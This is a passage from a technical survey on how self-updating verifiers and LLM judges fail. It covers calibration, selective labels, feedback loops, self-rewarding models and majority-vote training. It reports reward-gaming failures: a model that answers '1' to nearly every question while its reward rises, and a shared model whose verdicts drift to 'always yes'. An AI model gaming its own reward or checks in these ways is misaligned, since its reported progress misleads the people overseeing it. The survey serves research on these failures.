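| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts. Here it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.1. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and here it is 0.198. Negative log likelihood penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong verdict scores 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and 6.9 at 0.999.

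A verifier that is right 72 per cent of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.72 has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help in deciding which verdicts to check. The usual measure of whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the verifier that always reports 0.72, and 0.62 for the one in the table. A value below 0.5 means the verifier tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

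Qi and colleagues found this last pattern in three Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the models acted as judges, their token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49, so a team that kept only the most confident verdicts would tend to keep the errors. *VERDI* instead derives confidence from the judge's written reasoning. It splits the evaluation into sub-checks and measures how well the steps match the verdict, how clear the margin is on individual claims, and how well the evidence is grounded. A logistic regression combines these signals into one confidence score. This raised the AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70 on the Qwen models, and the method reached 0.72 to 0.91 on GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 to 0.80 on GPT-5.4-mini. Even the higher scores leave many confident errors, and fitting the regression requires labelled verdicts.

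Other work suggests that LLM judges are overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied ECE, the Brier score and three other measures to 14 models on JudgeBench. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) cites earlier findings that judges systematically express more confidence than their accuracy supports. It proposes estimating confidence with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, because they need less compute. These estimates are meant for routing easy cases to a cheap model and doubtful ones to an expensive judge or a person. An overconfident verifier sends too few cases onward. Giving it a reference solution can also improve its calibration, but this brings in evidence from outside the loop.

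### Why a calibration test goes out of date

Suppose a team tests its verifier on stored outputs and finds that verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time. That figure can be an average over different kinds of output. For example, the verifier might give a confidence of 0.9 for both short and long answers, but be right on 95 per cent of the short ones and 70 per cent of the long ones. If 80 per cent of the stored answers are short, the average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent.

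The generator then trains on the verdicts and writes more long answers until only 20 per cent are short. The verifier is now right 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75 per cent of the time at the same confidence. Its weights, prompt and score on the stored test have not changed. Its accuracy will probably fall further with an optimised generator, since training moves the generator towards outputs that the verifier overrates, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

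Refreshing the calibration therefore takes labels for current outputs, and the obvious place to look for them is in what happened after each verdict.

### Outcomes that exist only for accepted outputs

Outcomes of this kind are often available only for accepted code, because rejected code never runs. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) calls this situation selective labels and credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). Its standard example is a bank that learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

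In an invented example, a self-updating verifier learns from one-sided outcomes. It sees two types of output in equal numbers, accepts a type when it estimates that an output of that type has more than a 0.5 chance of being good, and updates that estimate from the outcomes it sees.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 60% | 80% |
| Initial estimate | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |
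| Outcomes seen per 1,000 outputs | 1,000 | 0 |
| Estimate after re-estimation | about 0.6 | 0.4 |

The verifier's estimate for type A was too high, and outcomes correct it. Its estimate for type B was too low, so it rejects every output of that type, sees no outcomes, and never corrects the estimate, which is an example of entrenchment. Of 2,000 outputs, the verifier judges 600 of type A and 200 of type B correctly, or 40 per cent. If it accepted every output, it would be right 70 per cent of the time.

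By then the loop has converged and its verdicts are consistent. Its calibration also looks perfect, because the only available outcomes are of type A, where the estimate now matches the truth.

More data of the same sort doesn't help. Kilbertus and colleagues prove a general version of this for rules that accept everything above a fixed threshold. If the initial rule rejects a group of cases that deserves acceptance, a rule can fit the observed outcomes as well as any other and still reject that group. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. The lender's model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and a maximum B, and can favour one group only by marking down the other. The disfavoured group makes up 90 per cent of applicants. Retraining on everyone's outcomes sets θ to 0, which accepts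 everybody. But if θ starts above 0, the lender sees outcomes only for the favoured 10 per cent, and retraining on them pushes θ to B, the value furthest from the right answer. The applicants don't change their behaviour, so selection alone causes the error.

### Accepting a few outputs at random

The direct remedy is to accept a small random sample of what the verifier would reject. If it accepts 5 per cent of 1,000 type B outputs, the team gets 50 labels, and about 40 of them will be good. The standard error of the estimated share is

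√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057.

An estimate of 0.8 is then more than five standard errors above the threshold of 0.5, which is ample evidence to start accepting type B. The sample lets through about 10 bad outputs, but it allows the verifier to stop rejecting the 800 good outputs in every 1,000 of type B.

The update rule also affects how fast the verdict changes. If the verifier counts its old estimate of 0.4 as 100 earlier labels, the new estimate is (40 + 40)/150 = 0.53, just enough to accept. If it counts the old estimate as 200 labels, the new one is (80 + 40)/250 = 0.48, and type B stays rejected for another round. A team might choose a cautious update rule for stability, but such a rule makes an entrenched mistake last longer.

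The team needs far more labels when the share of good outputs is close to the threshold. If type B were good 55 per cent of the time, putting two standard errors between the estimate and the threshold would take about 400 labels, which means 8,000 outputs at the same sampling rate. Where a bad output does real harm, as with exploitable code, the team can have people inspect the random sample instead of releasing it, or run it in a closed test environment if that would reveal the fault.

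Valdrighi and colleagues tried to limit the damage without labels for rejected cases. Their method assumes that similar cases have similar chances of a good outcome, differing by at most L per unit of distance between the cases. With L = 0.15, if accepted outputs are good 60 per cent of the time, outputs two units away are good between 30 and 90 per cent of the time. The method trains on real outcomes for accepted cases and on the worst-case loss over this range for rejected ones.

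In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than the others tested to the model that full information would produce. Adding accepted cases from earlier rounds to the latest ones made almost no difference. The method's weakness is that it needs L, which Valdrighi and colleagues mostly assumed they knew. Accepted cases alone cannot determine L when the threshold is fixed. To estimate it from data, they used a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so this method also relies on random acceptance. In the invented case, a range from 0.3 to 0.9 would include both the mistaken estimate of 0.4 and the true share of 0.8.

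### The price of one-sided feedback

Learning theorists study the same problem under the name apple tasting. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example, since users rarely check the messages a filter removes.

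They trace the model to Helmbold and colleagues (2000), who showed how to convert a learner that needs feedback on every item into one that needs it only on accepted items. Suppose the original learner wrongly accepts at most M₊ items and wrongly rejects at most M₋. Over T items, the converted learner makes an expected number of mistakes of at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

With M₊ = 10, M₋ = 4 and T = 10,000, the limit rises from 14 mistakes to 410. Only wrongful rejections appear under the square root, because the verifier still finds out about its wrongful acceptances. The limit grows with T, but as a share of all items it falls from 4.1 per cent at 10,000 items to about 0.4 per cent at a million.

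Two problems from Raman and colleagues show why a learner makes more mistakes when it gets feedback only on the items it accepts. In the first, exactly one kind of item is bad. The learner accepts everything until the bad kind turns up, makes one mistake, and rejects that kind from then on. In the second, exactly one kind is good. A learner that rejects by default never finds it, and one that keeps sampling makes a mistake each time it accepts a bad item, so the number of mistakes grows like √T. With feedback on every item, the learner would need only one mistake in either problem. Raman and colleagues show that for any set of candidate rules, if one of them is exactly right, the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T. When outcomes are noisy, as for types A and B, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows roughly like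 √T if the set of rules is simple enough to learn.

Random acceptance is the usual way to get the missing feedback, but a learner can also get it without randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a method that can learn every set of rules a randomized learner can, provided one of the rules is exactly right, and makes at most about √log T times as many mistakes. It still has to accept some items whose labels it doesn't know. A team whose users would object to random decisions could use a fixed schedule instead.

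Choosing which items to examine first can also help. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner has all n items in front of it and takes them in any order, as an employer does with a pile of applications when interviews are expensive. If outputs have a quality score and everything above some unknown cutoff is good, the learner can start with the highest score and work down, accepting each output until the first bad one and then rejecting the rest. It makes only one mistake this way. If an opponent chose the order and the scores could take any value, mistakes could grow in proportion to the number of outputs. But choosing the order helps little when only one kind of item is good, because no order of search shows where it is, and the number of mistakes still grows roughly like √n. A verifier that processes outputs in batches could gain from sorting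 them by score, as long as the score has some relation to quality.

### Runaway feedback

In the invented case, feedback stops for the rejected type. A related failure occurs when feedback arrives from everywhere but in proportion to past decisions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police to areas with many recorded crimes. Officers record crimes mainly where the software has sent them.

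Their model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added. When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If it started with one of each, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10 and 11 per cent, the officer ends up going to the area with the higher rate every time.

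Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation using figures for Oakland, California. Allocating patrols by the true crime rates would have put 56.7 per cent of them in the busier of two districts, but the urn model converged on sending 100 per cent there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the police are, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

The same thing could happen to a code reviewer that divides its effort according to where it has found bugs. If it checks the payment module most closely because most recorded bugs are there, it will find more bugs there, and the updated record will seem to justify that focus.

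The correction accounts for how often police visit each area. If they go to one area 90 per cent of the time, Ensign and colleagues discard 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in the other. The remaining records reflect the true ratio of crime between the two areas, and in their simulations the urn settled close to that ratio. Weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of being seen has much the same effect. With 5 per cent random acceptance, each labelled type B output counts as 20, which stops type A from swamping type B in a shared training set.

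Weighting cannot correct for cases whose outcomes had no chance of being observed. The hard threshold in the invented case is therefore worse than the urn, which always leaves both areas some chance of a visit. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels even when no hidden factor influenced the decisions. They propose filling some of the gaps using cases where human experts decide consistently. That can work where the experts are right, but it substitutes agreement for outcomes, and experts can share a mistake.

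### Learning from confident verdicts

A verifier can also supply the missing labels itself. In pseudo-labelling, it judges unlabelled outputs, keeps the verdicts above a confidence threshold, such as 0.9, and trains on them as if they were true. This is attractive because it needs no outside labels and drops the most doubtful verdicts. Some self-training systems use a model's own probability as its reward, or replay only examples on which enough of its votes agree.

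Suppose the verifier puts the chance that a third type of output, C, is good at 0.95, when the true share is 70 per cent. Every type C output passes the filter and gets the label "good", so re-estimating from those labels gives 100 per cent. The result would be the same if the true share were 95 or 10 per cent, because the calculation doesn't use the true share. Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to read evidence as support for existing beliefs. Type A's estimate of 0.7 was also too high, but it fell to 0.6 as real outcomes arrived.

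The effect spreads because a model that trains on many type C outputs marked "good" will usually raise its estimate for similar outputs. Some of those then cross 0.9 and join the next round of training. Outputs the verifier is uncertain about get no labels, though it could often learn the most from them. The selective version of Jwa and colleagues' judge learns only from its uncertain cases.

Raising the cut-off helps to the extent that confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The measurements by Qi and colleagues suggest caution. If nearly all token probabilities exceed 0.999, a cut-off of 0.9 filters out almost nothing, and if confidence is higher on errors, raising the cut-off makes the labels worse. Even a well-calibrated verifier loses its calibration when trained on these labels, because they replace estimates such as 0.95 with 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues list self-confirming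 loops among the typical failures of self-improving systems, and rank a model's self-assessment as the weakest signal such a system can use.

Training a verifier on its own confident verdicts, used as pseudo-labels, can help it adapt to the current generator's outputs. This works if nearly all the verdicts are right and the errors are scattered, because a few wrong labels then average out. A team can check both conditions by labelling a random sample of the confident verdicts by hand. Without that check, the team can't tell whether a growing share of confident verdicts means the verifier is improving or reinforcing its own mistakes.

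### Moving a threshold after each error

When true labels do arrive, a verifier can use a simple update from conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of possible labels and guarantee that the set will contain the true one with a chosen frequency. The verifier's set can be "good", "bad", or both, and if it is both, the case goes to a person.

In the basic method, a team takes a labelled calibration set and gives each case a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the verifier gave to the true label. To miss the true label at most 10 per cent of the time, the team finds the value q that about 90 per cent of these scores do not exceed. Each new output then gets a set containing every label whose score is at most q. If q is 0.6, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.4, so an output with a 70 per cent chance of being good gets only the label "good",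 and one with a 55 per cent chance gets both labels. The 10 per cent limit holds if the new outputs are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference, but a generator that adapts to the verifier breaks that condition.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the condition and adjust the threshold as labels come in. Let α be the target error rate and αₜ the level in use at step t, so that q is the value that a share 1 − αₜ of the calibration scores do not exceed. Set errₜ to 1 if the set missed the true label and to 0 otherwise. The update is

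αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in their experiments, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. An error makes the next set more inclusive, and nine successes cancel it out, so the level holds steady when one verdict in ten is wrong.

The long-run guarantee follows in a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every label, no error can occur, and the level rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty, an error is certain, and the level falls. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates from step 1 to step T shows that the total change in the level equals γ times the sum of (α − errₜ). Since the total change is limited, so is the sum, and dividing by Tγ gives

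|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005 T):

| Labelled outputs (T) | Greatest distance from the 10% target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.81 points |
| 100,000 | 0.18 points |

After 10,000 labelled outputs, the average error rate must lie between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent, whatever the generator did. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the 2020 US presidential election, predicting votes in about 3,000 counties arranged from east to west. With a fixed threshold, the share of intervals that contained the true result dropped well below 90 per cent whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive threshold kept it near 90.

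*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as holding only on average over the stream of data. The proof doesn't depend on how good the verifier's scores are, so the guarantee would hold even if they were random. The verifier would then meet its target by answering "both" most of the time.

The update also needs the true label after every verdict, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed or batched labels as an open problem. If labels exist only for accepted outputs, the update can run on those alone, but then the bound covers only them and not the wrongly rejected type B. Accepting a random 5 per cent of 10,000 rejected outputs would give 500 labels, but with γ = 0.005 the bound for that sample is 36 points, which is too loose to be useful. Raising γ to 0.05 lowers the bound to 3.8 points, but the threshold then moves ten times as far at each step. If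 a team uses the verifier's own verdicts in place of true labels, the bound still holds, but it limits only how often the verifier's sets disagree with those verdicts.

The update also does not control which errors occur. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 code changes affect how a program handles passwords. A verifier that is wrong about all of these and right about the other 9,000 has an error rate of exactly 10 per cent, which gives the update no reason to move the threshold. The team could keep a separate threshold for password code, but it would be updated from only 1,000 labels, and the bound would then allow an error rate as high as 28 per cent.

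## When the judge and the judged are the same model

A verifier that learns from its own confident verdicts tends to reinforce its mistakes. The risk is greater when the verifier is also the generator, because the same weights then produce both the answers and the verdicts. Developers use one model for both roles because it avoids running a second model and works where no stronger judge is available. A prompt can also describe the task of judging, so a model that gets better at following instructions might get better at judging too.

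### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues tested whether one model could improve at both following instructions and judging answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and two training sets drawn from human data. One held 3,200 instructions with good answers. The other held 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model had written a short justification and a score for an answer. They kept only examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Training on both sets produced M₁, the model that began the first round of self-rewarding.

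1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. M₁ writes four answers to each prompt.
3. M₁ scores every answer out of 5, using a prompt that adds points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. It does this three times, and the system averages the scores.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. The result is M₂.

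M₂ then writes and scores the answers used to train M₃. The scoring prompt stays the same, so this self-updating verifier's criteria change only through changes to its weights.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Pairs ranked as people ranked them (%) | Answer length (M₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1.0 |
| M₂ | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1.4 |
| M₃ | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2.3 |

The model improved as a judge even though the loop added no new examples of judging, but most of its skill came from the human data. A version trained without the judging examples ranked 65.1 per cent of pairs correctly. Those examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3.

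GPT-4 judged the comparisons in the table, and Yuan and colleagues warn that longer answers may account for some of the wins, since judges tend to rate longer answers higher. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. Performance on mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve in the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. They take this to suggest that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

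The loop was not fully closed, because it relied on the human data, the fixed prompt writer, and another company's model, Claude 2, whose comparisons of successive checkpoints determined when each round of training stopped. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations in a single setting and expect the gains to level off. The experiment shows that a model can improve as its own judge for a short while, but it was too brief to show whether the judge would stay reliable.

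Later methods try to make the judging more dependable. Meta-rewarding gives the model a third role, in which it compares its own judgments and trains on the ones it prefers. CREAM adds a regularisation term to the training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says this term is meant to make rewards more consistent from one round to the next, so that the preference pairs are more reliable. Neither method adds outside evidence. Meta-rewarding can correct only mistakes that the model recognises on a second look, and CREAM can make rewards more consistent while they remain wrong.

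### Why self-reward makes a model more decided

Fu and colleagues ask why such loops improve at all instead of falling apart. To make the question tractable, they replace the written judgment with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its own answer:

r(y) = log πₜ(y),

where πₜ(y) is the probability that the model in round t gives answer y to a prompt. The model earns more for answers it already finds likely. Other researchers have trained models with this reward, sometimes with better results on reasoning tasks than a trained reward model gave.

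Each round looks for a new model π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the old one. It maximises the average reward minus KL(π‖πₜ)/β, where KL is the divergence defined earlier and a larger β permits a larger move. Written out as a sum over all possible answers, the objective is

Σ π(y) [log πₜ(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/πₜ(y))] = −(1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/πₜ(y)^(1+β)).

Let Z be the sum of πₜ(y)^(1+β) over all answers, and let q(y) = πₜ(y)^(1+β)/Z, so that the values of q add up to 1. The objective then equals (log Z − KL(π‖q))/β. Z doesn't depend on the new model, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q. The best new model is therefore

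πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y)^(1+β)/Z.

The ideal update raises every probability to the power 1 + β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. With β = 1, the update squares them to 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling gives 0.69 and 0.31. The next two rounds raise the preferred answer's probability to 0.84 and then 0.96. The calculation doesn't use any information about which answer is correct, so the preferred answer gains probability at the same rate whether it is right or wrong.

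The effect on accuracy depends on how often the preferred answer is right. For example, we might sample one answer to each of 100 questions like this one.

| Round | Expected accuracy if the preferred answer is right on 70 questions | Expected accuracy if it is right on 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |

In the middle column, self-reward looks like learning, but it can't raise accuracy above 70 per cent, which the original model could reach without training by always giving its most likely answer. Self-reward also entrenches wrong answers. On a question where the model's preferred answer is wrong, the chance that eight samples include the right answer falls from 98 per cent to 26 per cent after three rounds, so a later verifier has fewer chances to find it.

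### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues measure how decided a model is by its policy condition number, κₜ. For each prompt, take the probability of the model's most likely answer, turn it upside down, and average the results over prompts:

κₜ = average of 1/πₜ(y*ₜ),

where y*ₜ is the most likely answer. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt. A model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.60 on every prompt has a condition number of 1.67, and one that spreads its probability almost evenly over M answers has a condition number close to M. Long answers push the number up because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its overall probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰ and the condition number is about 38,000.

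A single round of training on n samples can fail when the model starts out very undecided. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the favourite answer still has a probability of one half or less is at least of the order of √(κ₀ log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate models. Repeated rounds do better. After T rounds,

κ_T ≤ U + q^T(κ₀ − U),

where U is a fixed limit and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)). Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, a common tool for proving that feedback loops converge, because each round shrinks the distance to the limit by at least a fixed factor. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, q is about 1/11. If κ₀ is 50 and U is 2, the excess of 48 shrinks to 4.4 after one round and 0.4 after two.

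From this, Fu and colleagues bound how often the final model is still undecided. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the favourite answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The theorem assumes that γ and c are positive, that β is at most about 1/√n, and that the model can achieve the ideal update. Fu and colleagues prove it for a finite set of models and extend it to linear softmax models, which are far simpler than transformers. They leave full transformers to future work.

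The paper uses β in two opposite ways. In the objective, a small β keeps the new model close to the old one. In the loss function that carries out the update, the power becomes 1 + 1/β, so a small β can move the new model far from the old one. The two versions agree at β = 1. For n = 10,000, the theorem calls for a β of about 0.01, which would move a probability of 0.60 to 0.601 under the objective and almost to 1 under the loss, so only the loss fits the fast contraction.

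A poor starting model weakens the bound however many rounds are run, because it makes c small. Fu and colleagues stress that the starting model soon ceases to matter, since the term with κ₀ vanishes exponentially. But their definition of c includes round 0, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, and the κ₀ term is no larger than the first term in the brackets even at the start. Its disappearance leaves the effect of c in place. For the 100-token answer, c is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰. With n = 10,000, γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula then gives a bound of at least 19, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 1.

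The theorem also defines success by the model's own preference, so it guarantees that the model will converge on an answer but not that the answer will be right. A model that gives 0.99 to a wrong answer satisfies it as well as one that gives 0.99 to the right answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds align the model with itself rather than with an external preference, but they also present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases. The two-answer example contradicts that claim, since a slight lean towards a wrong answer grows from 0.60 to 0.96. The theorem does not directly explain the gains of Yuan and colleagues either, because their model earned reward from written judgments rather than from the probability of its answers.

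### When the most popular answer is wrong

In majority-vote training, often called test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, and the system takes the most common final answer as the label and rewards every answer that matches it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when the label is wrong, training makes the popular mistake more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin, while correct answers earn nothing. In the paper's measurements, the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

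*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case of reward inflation in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model trained on mathematics. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. By the last 50 steps, the model answered almost every question with "1", which is correct for about 2.4 per cent of the questions and accounts for all the remaining accuracy. Because the verifier was a vote, the model could maximise its reward by giving the same answer every time. Any measure of consistency would have shown steady progress.

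Collecting more votes doesn't help with such a mistake, because a larger sample only estimates more precisely which answer the model prefers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 16, 32 and 64 answers per question and found that larger samples made the labels less variable and training steadier. The paper also reports training another small model on AIME25, a set of hard competition problems, where nearly all the labels were wrong from the start. Agreement among the answers rose to almost 100 per cent, and accuracy ended at zero.

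*TRUER* (2026) surveys some of the proposed repairs. Self-Harmony rewords each question and keeps answers that win support under both wordings, which should remove mistakes that depend on the phrasing. SCRL gives positive rewards only when the consensus is strong. That would not have stopped the collapse to "1", where the consensus was almost total. CoVerRL also trains the model to verify answers and uses its verdicts to filter the labels, but the examples that teach it to verify come from the consensus too. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the reward directly trains the reasoning tokens but not the final answer tokens. This reduced the collapse without providing better labels.

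Majority-vote training often raises accuracy, as the two-answer example predicts for questions the model usually gets right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions for success as still unsettled.

### Confident mistakes earn the most undeserved reward

Whether a wrong vote does much damage depends on how strongly the model agrees with itself. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, compare the reward each answer gets with the reward it would get from the true label. If the majority answer is right, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, the average error is

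p_m + p_t,

where p_m is the share of answers that match the majority and p_t is the share that are right. The majority answers earn 1 when they should earn 0, and the right answers earn 0 when they should earn 1.

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times. If 4 answers agree on a mistake, 2 are right and 10 are scattered over other wrong values, the vote picks the wrong label. The scattered answers still correctly get no reward, so only 6 of the 16 rewards are wrong. *TRUER* calls this a "lucky hit". If instead 14 answers agree on the mistake, 1 is right and 1 has another wrong value, 15 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The vote therefore does the most harm where the model is most confident in a mistake. Chen and colleagues credit Tan and colleagues with diagnosing how this loop works in self-rewarding training, and add that a generator and an evaluator with shared weights have correlated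 biases.

Tan and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways to see which kinds of error matter. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. An undeserved reward pushes the model towards a wrong answer instead of just weakening the push towards the right one, as a missing reward does. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own predictions strengthened good updates when its majority answer was right and bad updates when that answer was wrong.

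They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward on about 17,000 competition-style problems. They tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each question.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of eight answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model's own judgments | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Model's majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
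| Share of the model's answers that agree | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True labels | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Both rewards based on agreement raised average accuracy but lowered the chance of finding a right answer in eight attempts, as in the two-answer example. Rewards based on true labels raised both measures. Rewards from the model's own judgments cut accuracy by almost half, whereas Yuan and colleagues found steady gains. The difference may be partly due to the subject, mathematics, where their model also failed to improve.

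RLER, the repair that Tan and colleagues propose, trains two copies of the model on different questions and pools their votes. Each answer's reward blends its share of the pooled answers with a score that is 1 if it matches the pooled majority and 0 if not. The majority score gets more weight when the pair is more confident. Suppose one copy gives a wrong answer in 7 of 8 attempts, the other gives the same wrong answer in 2 of 8, and all the remaining answers are right. The wrong answer wins the pooled vote by 9 to 7. If its pooled share, 0.56, is used as the confidence, the wrong answer earns 0.81 and the right one 0.19, whereas a majority vote by the first copy alone would have given them 1 and 0.

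RLER also trains on fewer copies of the majority answer when confidence is low, and at the end it merges the two models into one. It came within 1.4 points of training with true labels, which suggests that much of the damage comes from errors that only one copy makes. Mistakes shared by both copies remain. On questions where the pooled majority was wrong, selecting answers in this way lowered the average reward error only from 65.5 to 50.5 per cent.

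### Always-yes collapse

A vote or a log-probability follows a fixed formula, so training can raise it only by changing the answers. When the model judges its own answers in words, training can also make its verdicts more generous. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Another model first turns each prompt into a fixed checklist of yes-or-no requirements, such as "has exactly three bullet points". Command R7B writes several responses, then checks each one against every item, answering yes or no. A response that passes every item earns the full reward, and the others earn partial credit for the items they pass.

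Dash and colleagues measured real progress with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a simple program can check. When they trained the shared model on its own verdicts without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent by step 400, while the measured reward rose. They attribute this to always-yes collapse, in which the model answers yes to almost every item on every response. Good and bad responses then earn the same reward, so the generator can no longer learn from it.

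They give two reasons why a shared model is prone to this. The first is correlated priors, meaning that the responses the model generates most easily are also the ones it is most likely to overrate as a verifier. A calibration test on stored responses would not detect this.

The other reason is gradient coupling. With θ for the shared weights, the expected reward is the average of R_θ(y) over responses y drawn from π_θ, and its gradient has two parts:

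E[R_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)].

The first part makes highly rated responses more likely. The second makes the verifier rate the existing responses more highly, and it is zero when the verifier is a separate, frozen model. Both raise the expected reward, but only the first can improve the responses. Leaving out the second part doesn't separate the roles completely, since any change to the generator's weights also changes the verifier.

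Another experiment by Dash and colleagues helps separate the two causes. They trained the generator for 200 steps with a frozen copy of the original Command R7B as the verifier. This verifier shared the generator's initial blind spots, but training could not make it more lenient. The IFEval score ended at 73.8 per cent, almost exactly where it began. The weak verifier did not improve the generator, but the large decline appeared only when the verifier's weights changed along with the generator's. The frozen run was half as long, so the comparison isn't exact.

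### Three stabilisers for a shared model

Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards. First, the model votes several times on each checklist item, and Dash and colleagues count the item as passed when at least 75 per cent of the votes are yes. If the model says yes to a failed item 30 per cent of the time, the chance of at least six yes votes in eight is only about 1 per cent, but if it says yes 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 96 per cent. Voting makes occasional mistakes rarer but habitual ones more likely, so it can't prevent collapse by itself.

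The second safeguard trains the model as a verifier on labelled examples. Some come from a fixed set of responses with known labels, which serves as an anchor. Others are the model's own recent responses, which it labels by its own votes. An item with p of at least 0.75 becomes a positive example, one with p of 0.375 or less becomes a negative example, and the system leaves out the rest. The recent examples train the verifier on the responses it currently has to judge, but these pseudo-labels repeat any mistake that wins enough votes, and only the fixed set has labels that can disagree with those votes.

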